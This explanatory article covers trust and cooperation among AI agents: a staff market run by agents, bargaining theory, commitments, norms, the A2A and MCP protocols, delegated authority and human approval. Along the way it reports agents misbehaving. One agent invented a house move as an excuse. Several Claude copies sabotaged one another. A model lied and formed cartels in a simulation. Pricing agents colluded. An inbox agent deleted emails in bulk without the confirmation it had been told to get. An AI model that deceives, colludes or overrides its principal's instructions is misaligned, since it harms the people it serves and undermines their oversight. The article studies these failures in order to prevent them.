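# Trustworthy collaboration in multi-agent systems: interaction rules, conflicts of interest and agreement on values

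## What makes collaboration between agents trustworthy

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents, and often people, whose actions affect one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions such as sending messages, writing code, placing orders or spending money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Teams of agents already share programming work, and agents have begun to buy and sell for their users. Research on making these interactions dependable draws on distributed computing, game theory, social choice (the study of how groups combine preferences) and argumentation theory. Most experiments with agents built on language models date from 2025 and 2026.

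### A sale between two assistants

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company Anthropic set up among its staff in December 2025, in which agents did all the trading. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then received an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without going back to the employees for approval. In the run whose deals the employees later honoured with real goods, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

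In one sale, the seller's agent asked for around $75 for an old folding bicycle in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In two parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the bicycle for $38. One pair of sales proves little, but the averages show the same pattern. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

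Some of the mishaps had nothing to do with price. One agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving house to excuse a slow reply. These mishaps happened in a market of friendly colleagues where nobody was trying to cheat. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. They also found large differences in the deals that different models got for their users, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

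### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one party's estimate of how another will behave, while trustworthiness is how far a party actually behaves as others are entitled to expect. The participants in Anthropic's market saw no difference between the deals made by Opus and Haiku, so they had no reason to trust Haiku less, although it served its principals worse. Too little trust also does harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of the used-car market. The seller knows that the car is sound, but the buyer cannot check and doubts the seller's word, so the sale falls through. More trust in general would save the sale, but it would also make people with weak agents even less likely to check on them.

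The aim is to match trust to trustworthiness. Records, inspections and reputations help others judge how trustworthy an agent is. Making an agent more trustworthy means improving its competence as well as its good faith, since the agent that bought the second snowboard made a mistake without cheating anyone.

### One principal or several

A principal may deploy a team of agents because parts of a task must run at the same time, because one agent could not handle the whole task, or to guard against the failure of any one member. The members have no opposing interests to reconcile, but the team needs reliable communication and safe delegation, in which a sub-agent receives the limits of a task along with the task. It also needs protection against attackers who get in through the weakest member and against cascades, in which one member's error becomes the next one's input.

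Agents that serve different principals must also find agreements that benefit both sides and keep to them, stay within the law, and hold their own against counterparts that refuse to cooperate or attack them. Developers generally do not currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that what the leading laboratories have published about their multi-agent training concerns only subagents, which take their tasks from a coordinating agent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error alongside one another, does have methods for dealing with competing or hostile agents, but developers had not applied them to frontier models as of mid-2026.

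The number of principals is only a rough guide to how far agents' interests diverge. Two self-driving cars with different owners have nearly all the same interests on a stretch of road, because a collision would harm each of them far more than overtaking would help. Conversely, one organisation can accidentally set its own agents against each other. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and they began to sabotage one another. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, one of the strongest models tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

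### Alternatives, secrets and bad counterparts

What an agent should accept for its principal depends on what the principal would get without a deal, known as its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). To use invented figures for the bicycle sale, suppose the seller could get *s* = $30 from a repair shop and the buyer could find a similar bicycle elsewhere for *b* = $80. Any price *p* between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. The seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*, so the total gain is *b* − *s* = $50 at every price. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15; at $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. Checking only whether the deal beats the alternative would therefore pass both sales and miss the harm a weaker agent does by getting its principal a smaller share of the gain.

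Neither side normally knows the other's alternative. Facts that only one party knows are its private information, and an agent can easily reveal them. In the real market, the buyer's agent opened by announcing that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. But secrecy also causes losses. Suppose the buyer's agent knows only that *s* lies between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and can make one final offer. An offer of *p* succeeds with probability *p*/100 and gains 80 − *p* if accepted, so the expected gain, *p*(80 − *p*)/100, is highest at *p* = 40. Every seller whose alternative is worth between $40 and $80 refuses, so half of the sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Hammond and colleagues point out that such losses come from the parties' incentives, not a lack of skill, so more capable agents may not remove them.

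How to guard against a bad counterpart depends on what drives it. A self-interested agent breaks a rule only when that pays. Suppose a lie about the tyres would add $27 to the price, and the liar forfeits a $50 deposit if an inspection exposes it. If *q* is the chance of exposure, lying pays only while 27 > 50*q*, so an inspection that catches more than 54% of lies removes the incentive to lie. A Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing, may lie, sabotage or do anything else, even when that costs it money, so no deposit deters it. It may be malicious, broken or controlled by an attacker. The other agents can only check its messages against independent evidence, or arrange their decisions so that the result is right whatever it does.

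### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite having the same goal. For example, traffic can flow safely if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if some do each. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by giving two copies of GPT-3.5 extra training, one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the traffic scenes to both. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training. The experimenters built in the clash, and newer models have long since replaced these ones,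 so the figures show how miscoordination can arise but are weak evidence of how common it is. Agents that communicate better should miscoordinate less. In Anthropic's tests of agents programming together, newer models did get more of their work accepted into the shared code, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by staying out of each other's files.

Conflict here means any outcome, among agents whose goals differ but overlap, where another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. (Outcomes that can't be improved in this way form the Pareto frontier.) Such conflict doesn't require hostility. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This does little harm if one assistant does it, but if they all do, the restaurants look fully booked but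 are half empty, and the users would have done better with one booking each. The same problem can arise with shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is coordination that benefits agents or their principals at the expense of others who depend on the agents competing and whom the rules protect. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017 on. Margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. This evidence is indirect, because economists observed the margins but no agreement. An agreement may not have been necessary, since agents in Anthropic's pricing experiments matched each other's prices to the penny without any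 private channel.

Greater capability should help with miscoordination, where all the agents want the same result. It may worsen conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals differ from the desired outcome. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Training an agent to defer to its group makes teamwork easier, but Anderson warns that it also makes large-scale collusion easier. Training an agent to withstand exploitation can make it combative. After Anthropic tried this with Claude, the model lied and formed cartels in a simulated business.

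Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects (a small change spreads through the connections between agents), selection pressures (training or competition rewards bad conduct), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security (attackers gain new ways in through the links between agents).

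### Why good members are not enough

The central difficulty is that well-behaved agents can still form a group that causes harm. Each restaurant assistant serves its user faithfully, and each pricing program raises its owner's profit as intended. The harm comes from their combined behavior, so an inspector who examines the agents one at a time finds nothing to correct. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, describes such networks as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, conclude that alignment, an AI system's fidelity to the intentions of the people it serves, can no longer be treated as a property of a model in isolation. Theirs is a position paper, but Anthropic reached a similar view from experiments, which is that neither intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents guarantees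 coordination. Researchers are much less certain how often safe agents form a harmful group in practice than that they can. Conversely, designers can build a group that survives the failure of any one member.

Researchers anticipated much of this before language-model agents existed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems and should now study how groups improve their joint welfare. It grouped the necessary abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For example, when a car has to cross several lanes of busy traffic, another driver has to understand what it is trying to do, and the car has to communicate its intention. Even then, the other driver makes room only if the car will move on rather than stay in the lane (commitment). Institutions, such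 as congestion charges, shape the behaviour of all drivers. The paper also warned that the skills that help agents cooperate also help them exclude, collude and coerce. Language models have since made communication far easier, but commitment and institutions lag behind. An agent today typically enters a market without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to.

The mechanisms that could fill this gap build on one another. Interaction rules come first. They state what an agent may say, promise or do towards others, and the consequences of breaking these rules. With such rules, a promise can become a commitment, which is recorded along with the condition that triggers it and the result that fulfils it. A commitment means little if the agent had no authority to make it, so the agent also needs a mandate, the written limits of what it may decide or spend for its principal. Rules and mandates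 must still work under conflicts of interest, in which a party gains by acting against someone it serves or works with. Ensuring this requires a threat model, an explicit list of who might cause harm, why, with what powers, and what would stop them. Collusion needs separate treatment because it defeats any safeguard that relies on agents checking one another.

No safeguard is complete, so an agent must also estimate whom to trust before making joint decisions with others. Joint decisions start with consensus, in which all honest agents settle on the same permitted value even though some members may be Byzantine (faulty or malicious). Bargaining over prices and shares comes next, followed by the harder task of value negotiation, in which parties who disagree about what matters and how much look for a common rule or action through a vote, a formula, argument or mediation. The last problem is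 keeping all of this working as the system grows and its members change.

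## Rules for messages, promises and conduct

Suppose a seller's agent writes "I could do $65". That might be an offer the buyer can accept immediately, a hint, or an estimate that still needs the owner's approval. Two people would work out which from context, but agents from different companies may read it differently and then disagree about whether they have a deal. Interaction rules remove this doubt in three layers. Message rules specify who may send a message and when, and what each message counts as. Commitments record what the messages have promised. Norms govern conduct whether or not anyone has promised anything.

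### Message rules: the Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers on a network, called nodes, can assign tasks to one another without a central scheduler. The node that has a task to assign is the manager of that task, and the node that takes it on is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and a contractor can split up its task and become the manager of the parts.

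Smith's main example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors of its own, so it needs other nodes to collect data:

1. Node 25 broadcasts a task announcement. This has a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in area A), the details a bid must include (the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor) and a deadline.
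2. Eligible nodes rank the announcements they receive. Sensor nodes prefer a nearby manager, because communication is easier, so each one waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline and then bids. Node 42 bids with three sensors.
3. Node 25 wants different types of sensor spread across its area, and it picks bidders that together provide this. Its award to node 42 names two of the three sensors.
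4. Node 42 does the work and reports the results, either in instalments or all at once at the end.

The manager and the contractor choose each other, each using its own criteria. If the contractor breaks down, the manager detects the failure and announces the task again.

Every message has a fixed meaning. The most consequential message is the bid, which is binding, so a node that wins a task cannot refuse it. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but that would have added at least one message to every transaction. With binding bids, however, a node with several outstanding bids may win several tasks at once, leaving some in a queue while other nodes are idle. The manager, by contrast, can terminate a contract, and the contractor must then stop its subcontractors too.

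Smith also gave nodes a way to explain why they didn't bid. If a manager receives no bids, it can ask for an immediate answer of BUSY, INELIGIBLE or LOW RANKING (the node prefers other tasks). The manager should wait if every node is busy, but relax its conditions if none is eligible, since waiting won't help.

Smith's nodes all worked on the same problem and had no reason to cheat. A self-interested contractor could bid on every job and then do only the most profitable ones. Making bids binding would prevent this only if someone kept a record of them and there was a penalty for breaking them.

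### Commitments

Early standards for agent communication defined messages by the sender's state of mind. In the language published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, for example, an agent could properly inform another of something only if it believed it. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes, so nobody can tell whether it has followed the rule. The same is true of language models today. Singh's alternative was to define messages by the commitments they create, because anyone who has the record of messages and events can check those. A commitment has the form

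C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

which means that if the condition comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result. Node 42's bid, for instance, amounts to C(node 42, node 25, node 25 awards the task, node 42 delivers the signal data).

Now take the bicycle from Anthropic's market and add some invented deadlines. The seller's agent offers it for $65, which creates

C(seller, buyer, buyer pays $65 by Friday, seller hands over the bicycle by Sunday).

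The seller doesn't owe anyone a bicycle yet, but has to keep it available until Friday. If Friday passes without payment, the commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong. If the buyer pays on Thursday, the commitment becomes active and the seller owes the bicycle. The seller fulfils the commitment by handing the bicycle over by the end of Sunday, and violates it by failing to do so. The buyer can release the seller at any point. The seller can't cancel the commitment, because a promise that the debtor could dissolve at will would be worthless. Singh's scheme also lets the debtor (here, the seller) delegate the duty, for example to a courier, and lets the creditor (the buyer) assign the benefit to someone else.

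In a sale, the buyer usually makes a promise too, to pay once the bicycle arrives. If each side's promise depends on the other acting first, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. One side has to go first, and that is safe only if the other would suffer for breaking its promise.

Both sides must also be able to check the condition and the result. A delivery scan can show that the seller handed over the bicycle by Sunday. Whether it was "in good condition" is much harder to check, so the parties would need to agree in advance on who decides.

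Strict commitments can be wasteful when circumstances change. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the Contract Net to let a party cancel a contract by paying a fee fixed beforehand. Suppose the seller has promised the bicycle for $65, and then a third person offers $90. The first buyer could get a similar bicycle elsewhere for $80, so would lose $15 if the seller cancelled. With a cancellation fee of $15, the seller pays the fee, takes the $90 and ends up $10 better off, and the first buyer loses nothing. With a fee of $30, the seller would keep the original deal and that $10 gain would be lost. With a fee of $5, the seller would cancel even for an offer of $72, gaining $2 while the first buyer lost $10. The best fee therefore equals the other side's loss from the cancellation. In practice neither party knows the other's alternatives, so they have to guess the fee.

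### Norms and sanctions

One agent in Anthropic's market invented a house move to excuse a slow reply. It broke no commitment, because it hadn't promised anyone that its excuses would be true. To rule out such conduct, a market needs norms, which bind everyone who takes part. Norms set out what participants must do (obligations, such as disclosing known defects), may do (permissions, such as inspecting an item before paying) and must not do (prohibitions, such as selling the same item twice). A sanction is the penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a lost deposit or suspension from the market.

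Designers can enforce a norm by making violations technically impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or by leaving violations possible and penalising them. For example, market software can easily prevent a seller from selling the same bicycle twice by marking the listing as sold. But it has no way to detect a worn tyre, so it can only penalise a seller who hides one, by taking their deposit after an inspection.

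Blocking works best when software can recognise a violation before it happens and there are no good reasons for exceptions. It is also better than a penalty when the harm would be severe or irreversible, because a penalty comes too late to undo it, and when agents are Byzantine, because penalties don't deter them. A bank transfer to a forbidden country meets most of these conditions.

Penalties work better than strict limits when a rule has legitimate exceptions. A booking system could stop assistants from reserving a table at every restaurant in town by limiting each user to one table per evening, but it would then turn away a party of 14 that needs two. A charge for each table left empty would discourage the spare bookings without turning the party away. Suppose an assistant books five tables for a user who needs only one, and each spare table is worth $6 to the user as an extra option.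 With a $10 charge, the four spares would cost $40 and be worth only $24, so the assistant would stop booking them. The party of 14 would fill both its tables and pay no charge.

A fine doesn't hurt a language model directly, so penalties for AI agents work only if they fall on a principal who can correct or replace the agent, or if the agent reliably tries to avoid losses for its principal. Penalties also fail if the offender can come back under a new name, so they depend on knowing whom an agent acts for.

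Electronic institutions combine all these rules in one piece of software. A research group in Barcelona developed the idea in the 1990s, modelling it on a traditional Spanish fish auction. The designers divide the market into scenes, such as registration, auction and settlement. Each scene has a diagram of who may send which message and when, and another diagram sets how participants move between scenes. Each outside agent communicates through a software intermediary called a governor, which passes on only the messages allowed at that point in the scene and tracks the agent's obligations. A winning bidder, for example, can't leave before paying. The auction also used penalties, such as fines for buyers who bid more than their credit covered. This works well in a closed market with one operator, but agents that meet on the open internet have no common governor. Governance graphs, which Pierucci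 and colleagues propose as a defence against collusion, adapt some of these ideas to language-model agents.

### What current agent protocols standardise

In late 2026, two open protocols dominate discussion of how agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a payment service. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another, even one built by a different company. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) points out that the same agent will often use both, taking on a task through A2A and calling tools through MCP to carry it out.

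In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client (the party asking for work) does not see the memory, plans or tools of the agent it contacts. It gets an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, address and login methods. The client sends a message, and the agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through defined states: submitted, working, perhaps waiting for more input or authorisation, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent returns results as artifacts, such as documents or images.

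Version 1.0 of A2A enforces many of its message rules by regimentation. A client triggers an error if it writes to a finished task, and so does an agent that sends a status update before opening the task. Ghumare notes that the previous version tolerated looser sequences.

The match with the Contract Net is close, except at the points where Smith's rules create a binding promise:

| Step | Contract Net | A2A 1.0 |
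| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a partner | The manager announces a task and nodes bid | The client reads Agent Cards and picks an agent |
| Taking on the task | A bid commits the bidder in advance | The agent may reject the task at the start or later |
| Reporting | Interim and final reports | Status updates and artifacts |
| Stopping early | The manager terminates the contract and its subcontracts | The client requests cancellation, which may not succeed |

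Smith's protocol also included the directed contract, in which the manager skips the bidding and sends the task straight to a suitable node, which may refuse. A2A delegation works in essentially the same way.

An A2A message carries a sender role ("user" or "agent") and content, but no field that marks it as an offer, an acceptance or a release. If the bicycle's seller agreed to $65 over A2A and moved the task to "rejected" the next day, the seller would break no protocol rule. The buyer might also have no record of the agreement. The A2A Protocol specification lets the agent that runs the task decide which messages to keep in its history, and messages from before the task opened may go unrecorded. The specification prohibits clients from relying on messages to deliver critical information. It also doesn't require agents to filter out duplicates, so a buyer that resends an order after a network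 failure may order twice.

The agreement might still be legally binding. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. But a court would have to work out from free-form messages what the agents had agreed.

MCP is even further from recording promises between parties. Its messages are requests and responses in the JSON-RPC format, which let an application call a tool and get its output. The version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol's core stateless, so a server handles each request without relying on a remembered session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol change list, a server that needs continuity between calls issues an explicit handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A shopping basket, for example, could have such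 a handle. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that, for slow jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task handle instead of an immediate result. The client can use this handle to refer to the job, but it doesn't oblige the server to finish it.

The norms in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly protect users from their own software. Its principles require that users understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. According to the project's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), an action started from one of MCP's interactive forms goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. This helps the buyer whose agent is about to spend $65, but doesn't assure the seller that the money will arrive.

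### Current standards work

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. The Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that began in December 2025, sees the merger as a sign that the field is converging on one standard. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August 2026 that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP. The foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

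Adoption is harder to judge. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations and described production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT. In November, however, Rijo (2026) reported in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use among AI companies.

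Most of the recent work on both protocols concerns connections, versions, long-running jobs and identity. For example, A2A 1.0 added signed Agent Cards, which let a client verify who issued a card. The payment standards come closest to recording a commitment. More than 60 organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and the Linux Foundation reports that a compatible commerce protocol, UCP, can use AP2's mandates to capture cryptographic evidence that a user consented to a purchase.

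Developers could also add commitments to A2A without changing its core. An agent can list an extension on its card and mark it as required, and a client that doesn't declare support for it then gets an error. An extension for commitments could define structured offers and acceptances and require both sides to keep a signed copy. Someone outside the protocol would still need to settle disputes and hold deposits.

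### Are fixed rules too rigid for agents that can talk?

One objection to these rules is that language models don't need them. Smith's nodes exchanged filled-in forms because they couldn't do anything else, while today's agents can explain, ask and improvise. In *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents*, Google makes a similar argument against connecting agents through ordinary programming interfaces, which it calls "rigid and deterministic", while it calls agents "fluid and autonomous". The agents in Anthropic's market managed to trade in plain language, which supports the objection to some extent. Forms are also hard to design. Smith admitted that working out what should go in each slot for a new kind of problem remained a difficult task for the user.

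But the objection applies only to putting the whole conversation into forms. Agents can use forms for the few steps that create or end an obligation (an offer, an acceptance, a refusal, a release and a report that the work is done) and discuss everything else freely. Smith's protocol already allowed a mixture. It used a common language for messages that many nodes had to understand, and a special character let a manager and its contractor switch to a private one. A2A also allows a mixture, because a single message can contain both free text and structured data.

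In the bicycle sale, the agents could chat freely about the tyres. When the seller's agent was ready to commit, it would send a structured offer with an identifier, the item, the price and the two deadlines. The buyer's agent would accept by quoting the identifier. A message such as "I could do $65" would not be binding, and a duplicate acceptance would do no harm because it would refer to an offer the buyer had already accepted.

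Anthropic's market is weak evidence against this arrangement because the principals were colleagues, who could clear up a misunderstanding face to face, and strangers would not have that option. A fairer test would be to run the same market among strangers, with and without structured offers, and compare the number of disputes.

A drawback of this arrangement is that if the seller's agent says in the chat that it will include a lock but leaves it out of the offer, the buyer has no claim to it. Human contracts often have the same effect, through a clause stating that the written document is the entire agreement. The buyer's agent therefore has to compare the offer with the conversation before accepting, and ask for a corrected offer if the lock is missing.

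## Whom an agent acts for and when it must ask

Suppose the buyer's agent has formally accepted the offer of the bicycle for $65. The seller still doesn't know whether the agent acts for a real buyer, or whether that buyer allowed it to spend $65. Before relying on an agent's promise, the other party needs to know whom the agent acts for and what it is authorized to do.

### Finding the person behind the agent

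*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the solution to car registration. A number plate doesn't show the owner's name, but the authorities can use it to find the owner after an accident. Similarly, an agent could carry an identifier while a trusted intermediary keeps its principal's name and releases it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the victims of a romance-scam agent, who see only its persona and, without such a link, have no direct way to find out who runs it.

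The identifier has to belong to an instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own user, memory and tools. Both agents in the bicycle sale ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the model's name wouldn't show which side an agent represented. An ordinary website login isn't enough either, because it works only on that website and doesn't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

An identifier is not evidence that an agent is competent or honest. To provide that evidence, Chan and colleagues suggest certificates, in which an auditor vouches for facts such as which tools the agent can use or how it handles confidential information. Their reliability depends on how well the auditor checks those facts. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks at all, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.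 Thieves can also steal identifiers, and linking agents to people makes anonymity harder for those who need it, such as whistleblowers.

### From person to agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for an agent to prove what its principal has allowed. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons. For the bicycle, it would work like this:

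1. The buyer logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed file (a token) confirming who the buyer is.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes this instance of the agent, including any known limitations.
3. The buyer signs a delegation token, which is the mandate in machine-readable form. It contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can use it with a different agent. It also sets the scope (what the agent may do), the expiry time and an address where others can check whether the buyer has revoked it.
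4. The seller's agent checks all of this before relying on the acceptance, and records the transaction in a log.

When a delegation expires, the agent loses the authority it was given, but its principal remains responsible for it. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The delegation then expires, but Alice remains the agent's accountable owner.

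Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a delayed action can happen after the approval for it has ended. For example, an agent may queue a message with its user's approval, and the message may go out after the user has changed their mind. For revocation to work, software therefore has to check the agent's authority when the action happens, as well as when the agent plans it.

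South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to limit an agent on their own, though they are easier to write. Terms such as "sensitive data" are ambiguous, and attackers can trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Instructions can also fail without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent managing her inbox to "confirm before acting". According to *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026), the inbox was so large that the agent lost track of this instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user then checks and ordinary software enforces. An email service that refused to delete anything without Yue's confirmation would have stopped the agent even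 after it lost track of her instruction.

### From agent to sub-agent

When an agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent, it must not delegate more authority than it has itself. The sub-agent gets only the permissions its part of the task requires, which limits the damage an attacker can do by taking it over. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this privilege attenuation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*.

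The sub-agent's scope must lie within its parent's, its spending limit can't exceed what the parent has left, and its mandate must expire no later than the parent's. The sub-agent must also meet every condition that applies to the parent, and the parent may add more.

Suppose the buyer gives an agent $100 for a used bicycle and accessories, and the agent delegates the accessories:

| | Agent | Sub-agent |
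| --- | --- | --- |
| May buy | A bicycle and accessories | A lock and lights |
| Limit | $100, falling to $60 after delegation | $40 |
| Expires | Friday evening | Thursday evening |
| Conditions | The buyer approves anything irreversible | The same, and only from shops the agent has listed |

The sub-agent finds lights for $15 that the shop will take back, so it buys them without asking. It then finds a lock for $20 that it can't return, so it must ask the buyer. If the agent could approve the lock instead, delegation would remove a condition the buyer set. The buyer approves the lock, which leaves the sub-agent with $5. Meanwhile, the agent has negotiated a price of $65 for the bicycle but has only $60. It takes back the unspent $5 and asks the buyer to approve the purchase, since a private seller is unlikely to accept a return.

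If the agent had kept its full $100 limit after delegating, the two agents could have spent $140 while each stayed within its own limit. So when agents delegate spending, someone has to keep a running total as well as check that each mandate is narrower than the one above it. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves each amount against a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before issuing a single-use permission.

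Cryptography can enforce the other restrictions without a central record. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using tokens such as macaroons, which date from 2014. Say a payment provider issues the agent's token. It uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's contents:

*s*₀ = *H*(key, "bicycle and accessories, $100")

To delegate, the agent adds a restriction and computes a new code from the old one:

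*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "lock and lights only, $40")

It gives the sub-agent *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one, because that would require computing *s*₀ from *s*₁, which *H* is designed to make practically impossible. When the sub-agent tries to pay, the provider recomputes the codes from its key and rejects the token if they don't match.

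If the buyer revokes the agent's mandate, the sub-agent's mandate should end too. This is more complicated when a sub-agent works for several agents at once. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that preserves such a sub-agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid.

Long chains of delegation also blur responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues propose that if A delegates to B and B to C, B answers to A for C's mistakes and can seek compensation from C. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

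### Payment and identity standards

The payments industry has come closest to putting such mandates into practice. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed record of the user's authorisation, with a digital fingerprint of the transaction's contents. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. Version 0.2 of AP2 lets an agent buy something while its user is away, on instructions the user gave in advance. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-availability items as soon as they go on sale. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for the parties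 to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

A payment mandate limits how much the user can lose but doesn't ensure that the goods are satisfactory. Tomašev and colleagues noted in February 2026 that AP2 had no built-in way to hold the money until delivery or recover it after payment.

Proving authority can also weaken the buyer's bargaining position. A seller who sees a $100 limit has little reason to accept $65. Verifiable Intent, a companion standard from Mastercard and Google, partly addresses this by sharing only the information each party needs, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. A payment provider could confirm that the price is within the limit without revealing the limit. It should do this only after the two sides have agreed on a price,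 because otherwise the seller could test one price after another to find the limit.

Government standards are less advanced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten design principles for agent identity in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. China is also developing national standards for agent identity.

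### When to ask

An agent's mandate can't cover every situation. The agent that bought its principal a second snowboard in Anthropic's market broke no spending limit, but asking first would have prevented the mistake. Singapore's official framework for AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. An agent should also ask when it is unsure what its principal wants. Tomašev and colleagues warn that models tend to comply with any request that doesn't break a hard rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

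However, people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully, so an agent can sometimes prevent more harm by asking less. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent plans 40 purchases, each with a 5% chance of being a mistake. A mistake would cost $60 on four of the purchases and $5 on each of the other 36, so the expected loss is $12 on the four and $9 on the rest. If the agent asks about all 40, the principal skims the requests and catches only 10% of the mistakes, which saves $2.10. If it asks about just the four, the principal reads the requests properly and catches 90% of those mistakes, which saves $10.80. Attention won't always fall this steeply.

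Excessive requests also create a misleading record, with a person's approval logged for every step even though nobody really checked them. Tomašev and colleagues caution against including people in a chain merely to absorb liability.

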